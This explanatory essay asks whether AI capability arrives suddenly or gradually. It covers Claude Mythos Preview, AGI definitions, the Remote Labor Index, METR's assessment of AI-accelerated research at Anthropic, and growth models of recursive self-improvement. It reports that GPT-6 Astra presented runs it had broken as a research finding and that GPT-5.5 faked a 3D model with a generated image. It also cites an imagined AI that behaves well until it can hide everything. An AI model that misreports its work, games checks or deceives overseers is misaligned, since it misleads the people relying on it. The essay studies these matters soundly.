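The best candidate for a recent jump in general ability is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release generally. Before Mythos, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen in a straight line on the company's own version of the capabilities index, which uses a different and probably larger set of tests. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February, and Mythos scored about 161 two months later.

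The slope of the new line depends on where it begins. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break comes at Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 if it comes one model later. Because the estimate more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model, it is weak evidence of a trend, and it is safer to treat Mythos as a single advance. Mythos gained 8 points in two months, against an expected 2.6, which puts it about four months ahead of Anthropic's earlier line.

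Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computation to train Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and so might be about five times as large. Third, models might have learned general skills that carry over from long tasks to still longer ones. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's own researchers much faster. Todd found the first two explanations the most plausible.

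If the gain came from extra computation, it would be real but hard to repeat. A company that multiplies its spending on one model gets an advance sooner, but it can't do that every two months. Anthropic credited the gain to human research and said that AI had given no significant help, though it kept the details secret.

A reader of Todd's post raised a good objection to the third explanation. If skill at tasks of several weeks carried over to tasks of several months, a junior programmer who could deliver a large feature alone would be nearly ready to direct a project of a million lines of code. In practice, programmers take years to progress from one to the other.

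Epoch AI's scores support the idea that Anthropic was catching up. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 when it came out in February, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in early March. An unofficial conversion to the same scale gave Mythos about 161, which was probably slightly too high because Anthropic had anchored its index to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So Mythos was four months ahead of Anthropic's own trend but at most about one month ahead of the industry's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro matched Mythos sixteen days after Mythos was announced.

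Todd also predicted that METR would measure an 80% time horizon of about six hours for Mythos if the model was really as far ahead as Anthropic's index suggested. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) relays a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. That is about half of what Todd expected, but three times the figure for Opus 4.6, and the tripling took two months instead of the usual seven or so. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had not expected three to four hours until the end of the year. Mythos therefore looks several months ahead of trend on long programming tasks, even though it fell short of Todd's test.

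The evidence from revenue is similarly mixed. Todd likes to measure progress by revenue because it is hard to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies (without Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But total growth can speed up even if no company's growth does. Suppose one company has 90% of sales and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has 10% and grows 10-fold. Their combined sales grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI and Anthropic have had growth rates roughly like these.

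Public models after Mythos did not keep up its pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, returned to the earlier trend. Claude Fable 5 set the record on Epoch AI's index in June with 162.5, and no later model had beaten it by the start of August. Starting from 161 in April, the record would have reached about 183 by then at 67 points a year, about 170 at 29 points a year, and 165 or 166 even at the ordinary 14 points a year.

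The index covers only models that outsiders can test. METR later estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had up to late 2025, so Mythos may have been an early sign that progress inside the company had sped up. In the public data, Mythos was one large step that other developers matched almost immediately, and it was far too small to count as a discontinuity.

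## Would a system become good at everything at one moment?

In forecasts of a sudden arrival, one system usually crosses a single threshold. The LessWrong commenter's threshold was being good at everything. That threshold is hard to locate because a model can be excellent at one kind of task and very bad at another.

### Definitions of AGI

Many definitions of AGI set a single threshold. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several, including one that requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The definition in OpenAI's charter requires only highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines it as an AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. His definition leaves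 out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, since using a computer is only part of them.

Other definitions have grades. In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that separate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (how many kinds of task it can do). The standards apply across most tasks:

| Level | Standard |
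|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses this scheme to rate AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso and the general systems of about 2024 as only Emerging. "Bad at everything, but better than random" also sounds like Emerging, the bottom level, though GPT-2 probably fell short even of that.

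DeepMind's levels still rely on thresholds, five instead of one, and they treat generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who also grade generality in five steps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that no fixed procedure governs how DeepMind's levels or the choice of benchmarks would change. A system's level could therefore depend on who chooses the tasks.

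*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten equally weighted areas of mental ability, and a score of 100% means AGI. The areas are based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists use to design IQ tests.

| Area (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
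| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029. But three of the ten areas didn't improve, so a line through any of those never reaches 100%. The total can look more than halfway to AGI while one necessary area is still at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills and professional know-how out of the score, and they warn that it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

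### A hundred kinds of task

The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Suppose "everything" consists of a hundred kinds of task, and AI becomes good at them one at a time, at even intervals over ten years. It would master a new one about every 37 days, and the share of tasks it does well would rise by ten percentage points a year.

"Good at everything" stays false for ten years, then becomes true on the day the system becomes good at the last of the 100 tasks. It improves no more that day than it did with each of the 99 earlier tasks. The suddenness comes entirely from requiring all the tasks. Requiring only most of them would produce an equally abrupt change at the 51st task, nearly five years earlier.

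Jobs make the end of the process steeper, because a job usually needs several kinds of task. Suppose each job needs ten of the hundred, chosen at random:

| Years elapsed | Tasks done well | Jobs AI can do completely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.06% |
| 8 | 80 | 10% |
| 9 | 90 | 33% |
| 9.9 | 99 | 90% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% |

AI becomes able to do two-thirds of the jobs in the last year, even though its progress on the tasks is no faster than before. Long chains of steps suddenly start to succeed for the same mathematical reason. This jump in jobs would matter a lot to employers, unlike the moment when the word "everything" becomes accurate, but it would take a year or two instead of a day.

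The even spacing also understates how long the last task could take. Suppose instead that AI has the same chance of mastering each remaining task in any given month, and that it has mastered half of the 100 by year five. On average, it then masters the 90th after about 16 years, the 99th after 30 and the last after 37. A single task delays "everything" by seven years, while hardly anyone notices the difference. And if someone thinks of a 101st task that AI can't do, the claim that it is good at everything becomes false again.

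An AI could improve suddenly if many tasks require the same missing ability. Suppose 40 of the 100 tasks require an AI to remember what it learned last week, and it has every other ability they need. One advance in memory would then take it from 60 tasks to 100. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so this possibility is worth taking seriously, but nobody knows how many kinds of work AI can't do because of that gap, or whether memory would improve all at once.

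### Hard tasks done, easy tasks failed

Researchers often call uneven ability "jagged". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts the 2025 Olympiad gold medal with a test of reading analog clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. Robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in a simulated test but only 12% of real household tasks. These results come from different kinds of systems, so they are better evidence of uneven ability across the field than within any one model.

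In November 2026, Mollick tested one model, Claude Fable 5.2, on a wide range of work. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a games console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. It read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first try. It then rebuilt a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, a job that Mollick thinks would have taken people months.

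The first version of the course was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI and says its gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. He sometimes couldn't tell whether the AI had poor taste or he had given it poor instructions.

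A model's abilities vary less across the subjects that companies train for hardest. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, on scales comparable to Epoch AI's main index. That index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the six-point gap is about five months of progress. Even so, Claude Fable 5.1, which has a lower overall score, beat GPT-6 Astra at software engineering with 167.

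Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work as they would an employee's, on jobs such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. While running an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

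The researchers had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step, which is how the hundred-task example would look from inside an office. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's index, but neither met the employee standard either, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

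### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index*, the widest test of paid work so far. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere, then discarded any they couldn't test fairly. The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

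Each project has a written brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare the two results and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects, or about six. Evaluators found 46% of the agents' work to be poor quality and 36% incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. But when they compared agents with one another, newer models generally did better than older ones, so there was progress that the pass rate was too coarse to show.

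| Model | Date | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | Oct 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | 41.3% |

The last two figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Percentage points exaggerate the final step, because percentages tend to move fastest in the middle of the scale. The rate doubled in about two months, which in percentage points is roughly ten months ahead of the trend from Manus to GPT-6 Astra. Comparing the odds of acceptance by ratio corrects for this. The odds were 1 to 39 for Manus, about 1 to 4 for GPT-6 Astra and 7 to 10 for Fable 5.2, which puts the last step less than three months ahead of the trend.

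Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reported the Fable 5 result, describes a much better setup for the agents: a desktop with more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Nobody has measured how well the earlier models would have done with the same setup.

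The Center also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and using 3D software is one of the things AI agents are worst at.

On the Remote Labor Index, success also didn't fall as the human working time rose, which doesn't fit the time-horizon picture that longer tasks are harder. Models took minutes to finish some artwork and code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

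A score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would not show that a system is good at everything, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client (such as tutoring) or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. On its *Remote Labor Index* page, Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info", the rating it gives when its reviewers can't tell whether a test is sound.

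### Skills added one by one, or learned together

Whether AI masters the last tasks one by one or all at once depends partly on why its ability is uneven. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped popularise neural networks, thinks developers build much of that ability piece by piece. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he explains that training on the public web gave models a broad start, but that companies have now used nearly all of it. To improve a model in a specialised area of finance or medicine, they may have to find or generate text on it, then clean and rewrite that text. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise. People learn from far less data and apply what they learn to a far wider range of tasks.

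The 2024 acceleration fits this account, since it showed up mainly in the fields where companies had trained their models hardest. An older LessWrong post, *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)*, raised the same issue. It proposed that a large AI company could already reach average human performance at any task it invested enough in. One reply was that a method that needs the world's best engineers for months on every problem is very different from one that solves general problems, because so few of those engineers exist.

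On the rival view, learning one thing helps with many others. GPT-2's unexpected ability to translate some French was early evidence. Stanford HAI cites a recent case, Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3. A study of more than 18,000 of its videos found that it could simulate floating objects and solve mazes without being trained to do either. Mollick's keyboard is another example, because probably no company had prepared training data on turning that device into a console.

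The Remote Labor Index is harder to interpret. Its projects come from 23 kinds of work, and most are private, so developers can't have trained on those directly. A rise in scores from 2.5% to 41.3% therefore suggests that a good deal of skill carries over from one kind of work to another. But developers could have bought or commissioned similar work in each field and trained on that, in which case scores would rise together even if no skill carried over.

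Ng concedes that models generalise to a limited degree. The evidence suggests that they can make a fair attempt at tasks nobody prepared them for, but reaching a professional standard often seems to take work on that particular field. If so, a system would become good at different tasks at different times, with those that are hardest to practise or mark coming last. The more ability carries over between tasks, the more tasks it would become good at together, and the more a single missing ability could matter.

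### Would anything change on the day?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Two months later, Mollick still said "almost" of a newer model, and Epoch AI was still sending work back. It was harder to agree on whether AGI had arrived than on whether the first atomic bomb had gone off.

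The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan drew that contrast in a 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that no threshold of ability brings immediate effects, because businesses first have to build products around a new ability and reorganise their work, and laws and habits have to adjust, all at human speed. They also distinguish an AI's abilities from the power people give it. On their account, a company's announcement of AGI would give governments and businesses no reason to act differently, and people could recognise AGI only in hindsight, by its effects. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* likewise notes that to change a society, a general technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions.

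Prices give another reason to expect staggered effects. Suppose a client lets an AI try a job, checks the result, and hires a person if it isn't good enough. This saves money only if the AI's chance of success is above

(cost of the attempt + cost of checking) / cost of hiring a person

If an attempt costs $50 and checking it costs $20, AI is worth trying on a $200 job once it succeeds 35% of the time. On a $630 job, close to the average in the Remote Labor Index, 11% is enough. Steady improvement would therefore make AI worth trying on different jobs at different times, and on most of them long before it is good at everything.

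The argument is weaker if general AI differs from earlier machines in the way Mazeika and colleagues suggest. People who lost work to electronic calculators could retrain for jobs that calculators couldn't do. An AI that had learned all of today's remote work, and hadn't just memorised it, could probably also learn the jobs people retrained for. Past technologies would then be a poor guide to how long the effects take.

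Kapoor and Narayanan also assume that an AI's influence depends on people adopting it. But Yudkowsky's imagined AI, which behaves well until it is sure it can hide everything, would not need anyone to reorganise a business around it. A company that used its own model for its own research would not need this either.

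## Could AI doing AI research turn small steps into a sudden change?

An AI company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it to customers. The model takes over part of the work, such as writing code or running experiments, so the company finds improvements faster and finishes a better model sooner. That model then takes over more of the work. Each model might be only slightly better than the last, but the time between them would keep shrinking.

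Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point of this process recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it hasn't reached this point and that reaching it isn't inevitable. Experts disagree about how much the process matters before then. *When AI Builds AI* summarises a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It describes some experts who think progress could speed up dramatically and others who see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

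### Does the feedback grow or fade?

Better AI does more research, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A simple growth model combines both effects in one number, r. This is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips never changes. To double efficiency again, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

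2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go like this:

| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 29 months | 12 years |
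| 0.5 | 12 months | 8 years | 256 years | 511 years |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the model infinitely many doublings happen in a finite time (46 months if r is 1.25). Real software would hit some limit first, but it might improve enormously before then. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and when r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

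A company that keeps buying chips can avoid the fading. If r is below 1 and the number of chips doubles c times a year, software settles to a steady rate of

r × c / (1 − r) doublings a year

If r is 0.8 and chips double yearly, software would double four times a year. If research effort grew only in step with the chips, without better software adding to it, software would double 0.8 times a year. So the feedback could make progress five times as fast even when it is too weak to cause runaway growth.

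Tom Davidson used 1.25 as his best guess for r in his model of takeoff. Researchers estimate r from fields such as image recognition, by comparing how fast research effort grew with how fast the computation needed for a given result fell. Both are hard to measure, and Davidson has since used a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range covers every row of the table, so the historical estimates don't settle whether the feedback would run away.

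### How long did Davidson expect takeoff to last?

Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could do all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020 and counted what AI could do, whether or not businesses had adopted it. He gave about a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten.

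These figures depend on how much more effective compute a company needs to train the 100% system than the 20% one, and on how fast its effective compute grows. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, so a company can double it by using twice as many chips or by making its training method twice as efficient. Davidson's best guess was that the 100% system would need about 10,000 times as much. An increase of that size requires 22-fold growth a year if it happens over three years, and 2.5-fold growth a year if it happens over ten.

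The speed of AI progress depends on spending, better chips and better algorithms. As AI can do more tasks, it also does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so the second half of the distance may take less time than the first.

The model is compute-centred because it assumes that enough effective compute, used with methods somewhat like today's, will eventually produce a system that can do every task. Anyone who thinks language models lack an essential ingredient, as Steven Byrnes does, will reject that assumption. The 10,000-fold gap is also a guess, and a hundredfold gap would take half as long to cross at the same speed.

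Davidson's median is an example of many small steps in quick succession. Going from 20% to 100% in three years means adding about two percentage points a month.

### What would hold the feedback back?

A research project contains many kinds of work, and speeding up one kind leaves the others as they were. If AI speeds up a share f of research time by a factor of s and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by

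1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of research time sped up | 10 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If half the work became instant and the other half took as long as before, the whole would only go twice as fast. This is a good reason to doubt that a company will make progress ten times as fast just because its programmers write code ten times as fast.

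But under the same formula, small steps could also lead to a sudden change. If AI does its share of the work instantly, taking over the first 20% raises the pace of research by a quarter. Going from 80% to 90% doubles the pace, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. So even if AI took over research work at a steady rate, people would notice little change for a long time and then a very large speedup.

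Some of the remaining work may be impossible to hand over to AI, because it consists of waiting for computers. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a faster researcher doesn't make a training run shorter. A company whose chips are already busy can't run ten times as many experiments because it has ten times as many ideas.

One reply is that when some kinds of work become easier, researchers do more of them to save on what is still scarce. They might spend more thought on choosing experiments, for instance, or write more careful code for small tests before running a large one. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a Cobb–Douglas formula. If the formula gives researchers' work and computing power equal weight, and computing power stays the same, making researchers s times faster makes research √s times faster.

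| Researchers' speed | Total, fixed mixture (half of time sped up) | Total, flexible mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 times | 1.8 | 3 |
| 12 times | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 |
| unlimited | 2 | no limit |

Both columns show large losses between the researcher's desk and the finished model, but only the fixed mixture has a ceiling.

Even the flexible version makes runaway feedback much harder to get. If the number of chips is fixed and twice as many AI researchers do only 1.4 times as much useful research, then r has to be above 2, not 1, for the doublings to get shorter, and Davidson's 1.25 would no longer be enough. But more efficient algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, which lowers the r required. Much of the disagreement about runaway progress therefore depends on whether small experiments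 can replace large ones.

Company data could help to settle this, though not easily. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to use the increase in Anthropic's code output to estimate how much faster its researchers had become. A reader pointed out that if half of research is not coding and nothing can replace that half, code output should at most double, unless some of the code is wasted. A larger rise could mean that researchers have found ways to use more code, or that the extra code isn't worth much. Another reader said that, in their experience, teams now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

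### What did METR find at Anthropic?

The most direct evidence on the feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

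The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Mythos Preview had stood out in April.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
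| Same index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The second row matters more than the interval in the first. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval allows only for errors in each model's score. The estimate changes much more with the assumed spread of difficulty among the test questions, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis raised the same problem about the units of AI indexes.

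METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Unlike earlier analyses, METR's analysis included models that Anthropic had never released. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most employees, so the results don't depend on when the company chose to launch a product. However, METR saw only records of these models and didn't try them itself.

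Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but outsiders have to trust its judgment about the removed evidence.

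Two other facts affect how much to trust it. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thought other factors had contributed a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff did not agree on a view.

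Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, one of the more detailed models of this feedback was badly wrong about its timing.

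Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes backwards through the bottlenecks:

1. Progress comes from more computation and better algorithms. If computation grows at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. When each normally contributes half of progress, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. When algorithms contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
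2. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three. With the flexible formula, the researchers' speed has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of this, she guesses that the researchers need to be about ten times as fast as they would be without AI.

She compares this with giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. A team of ten would achieve less, because its members would have to coordinate.

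Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The match with Cotra's figure is also less impressive than it looks, because hers depends on the assumption that researchers' work counts for half of research. Her second step would give about three to five times if that share were two-thirds, and eight to 27 times if it were a third.

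If computers and other unchanged work take up half of research time, the fixed-mixture formula limits the improvement to a factor of two, which is less than required. So if METR and Cotra are both roughly right, either AI has sped up well over half of the work or researchers have found ways around the bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. One of METR's interviews gives a small example of how this might work. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and with AI they try far more of them.

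In a November 2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested another cause. The acceleration of 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning training. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup in their rate of improvement, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited the first speedup to AI doing research, because AI agents were still too weak. The second may be the same gain from reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year later.

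This fits both the public scores and METR's view that factors other than AI played a large part at first. METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause by October are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation. An 80% share for AI is possible, but the public evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that Anthropic sped up.

### What had Anthropic reported itself?

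METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not the argument. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that matters most for the feedback, which is that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

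In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The unpublished version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

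Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so it is hard for anyone else to check.

Even at face value, 26% is too small a share to double the pace of research by itself. If Claude did that part of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. That is quite possible, because AI can help with work it doesn't lead. But METR reported that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

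Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models.

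The announcement is therefore partly a forecast. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but the company didn't claim to have crossed it.

### Is this a jump, a trend break or steady acceleration?

A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic's models about eleven months ahead of the old trend. That is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a discontinuity, and the gain came through a series of models. At a constant 1.9 times the old rate, it would take about eleven years to get ten years ahead.

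A smaller jump is still possible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress stepped up once at Mythos and then continued at its old rate. But the internal models kept improving faster than the old trend, which rules this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the rate afterwards is 1.63 times the old one.

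The best description for now is a trend break, perhaps with a jump of a few months inside it. Runaway feedback would instead produce a rate that keeps rising, but one year of data can't tell the two apart, as the table below shows. It gives three ways the gains could continue if the index used to gain 15 points a year and has just gained 29. In the last row, the yearly rate started at 15 and has risen evenly ever since.

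| What happened | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, then the old rate | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| Trend break | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Steady acceleration | 29 | 57 | 85 |

Halfway through the first year, the trend break and the steady acceleration differ by only 3.5 points, not much more than the gain from a single good release. By the end of the second year, they differ by 28 points. So the scores of Anthropic's internal models up to October 2027 should distinguish them easily, provided the tests are hard enough. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are already becoming too easy.

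A second year at 29 points wouldn't show that the feedback had stopped. Cotra points out that a company using up easy ideas twice as fast needs more and more help from AI to maintain its new pace, because its human staff grows no faster than before. AI's contribution could still be increasing, but only fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If nostalgebraist is right, the rate should instead fall once Anthropic has used up the gains from reasoning training, however much of the research Claude is leading by then.

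## How long did people expect it to take?

The LessWrong commenter allowed a hundred or even a thousand years for the change from bad to good, and published forecasts from around 2020 varied almost as widely. Forecasters usually give a median date, the year by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists the median dates of several models of AI progress. The median was after the year 3000 in a model based on how often researchers have important insights, and 2052 in one based on comparisons with the brain. At the short end, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people within nine years.

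The answers to a single survey could cover much of this range. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. People could pick any year up to 5000, or "never". Their *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) gives an overall median of 2040 but an average of 2081, because a few very late answers pull the average up. If ten people say 2040 and one says 5000, the median is 2040 and the average is 2309. The median is therefore the better summary, but it doesn't show that some people expect to wait for centuries.

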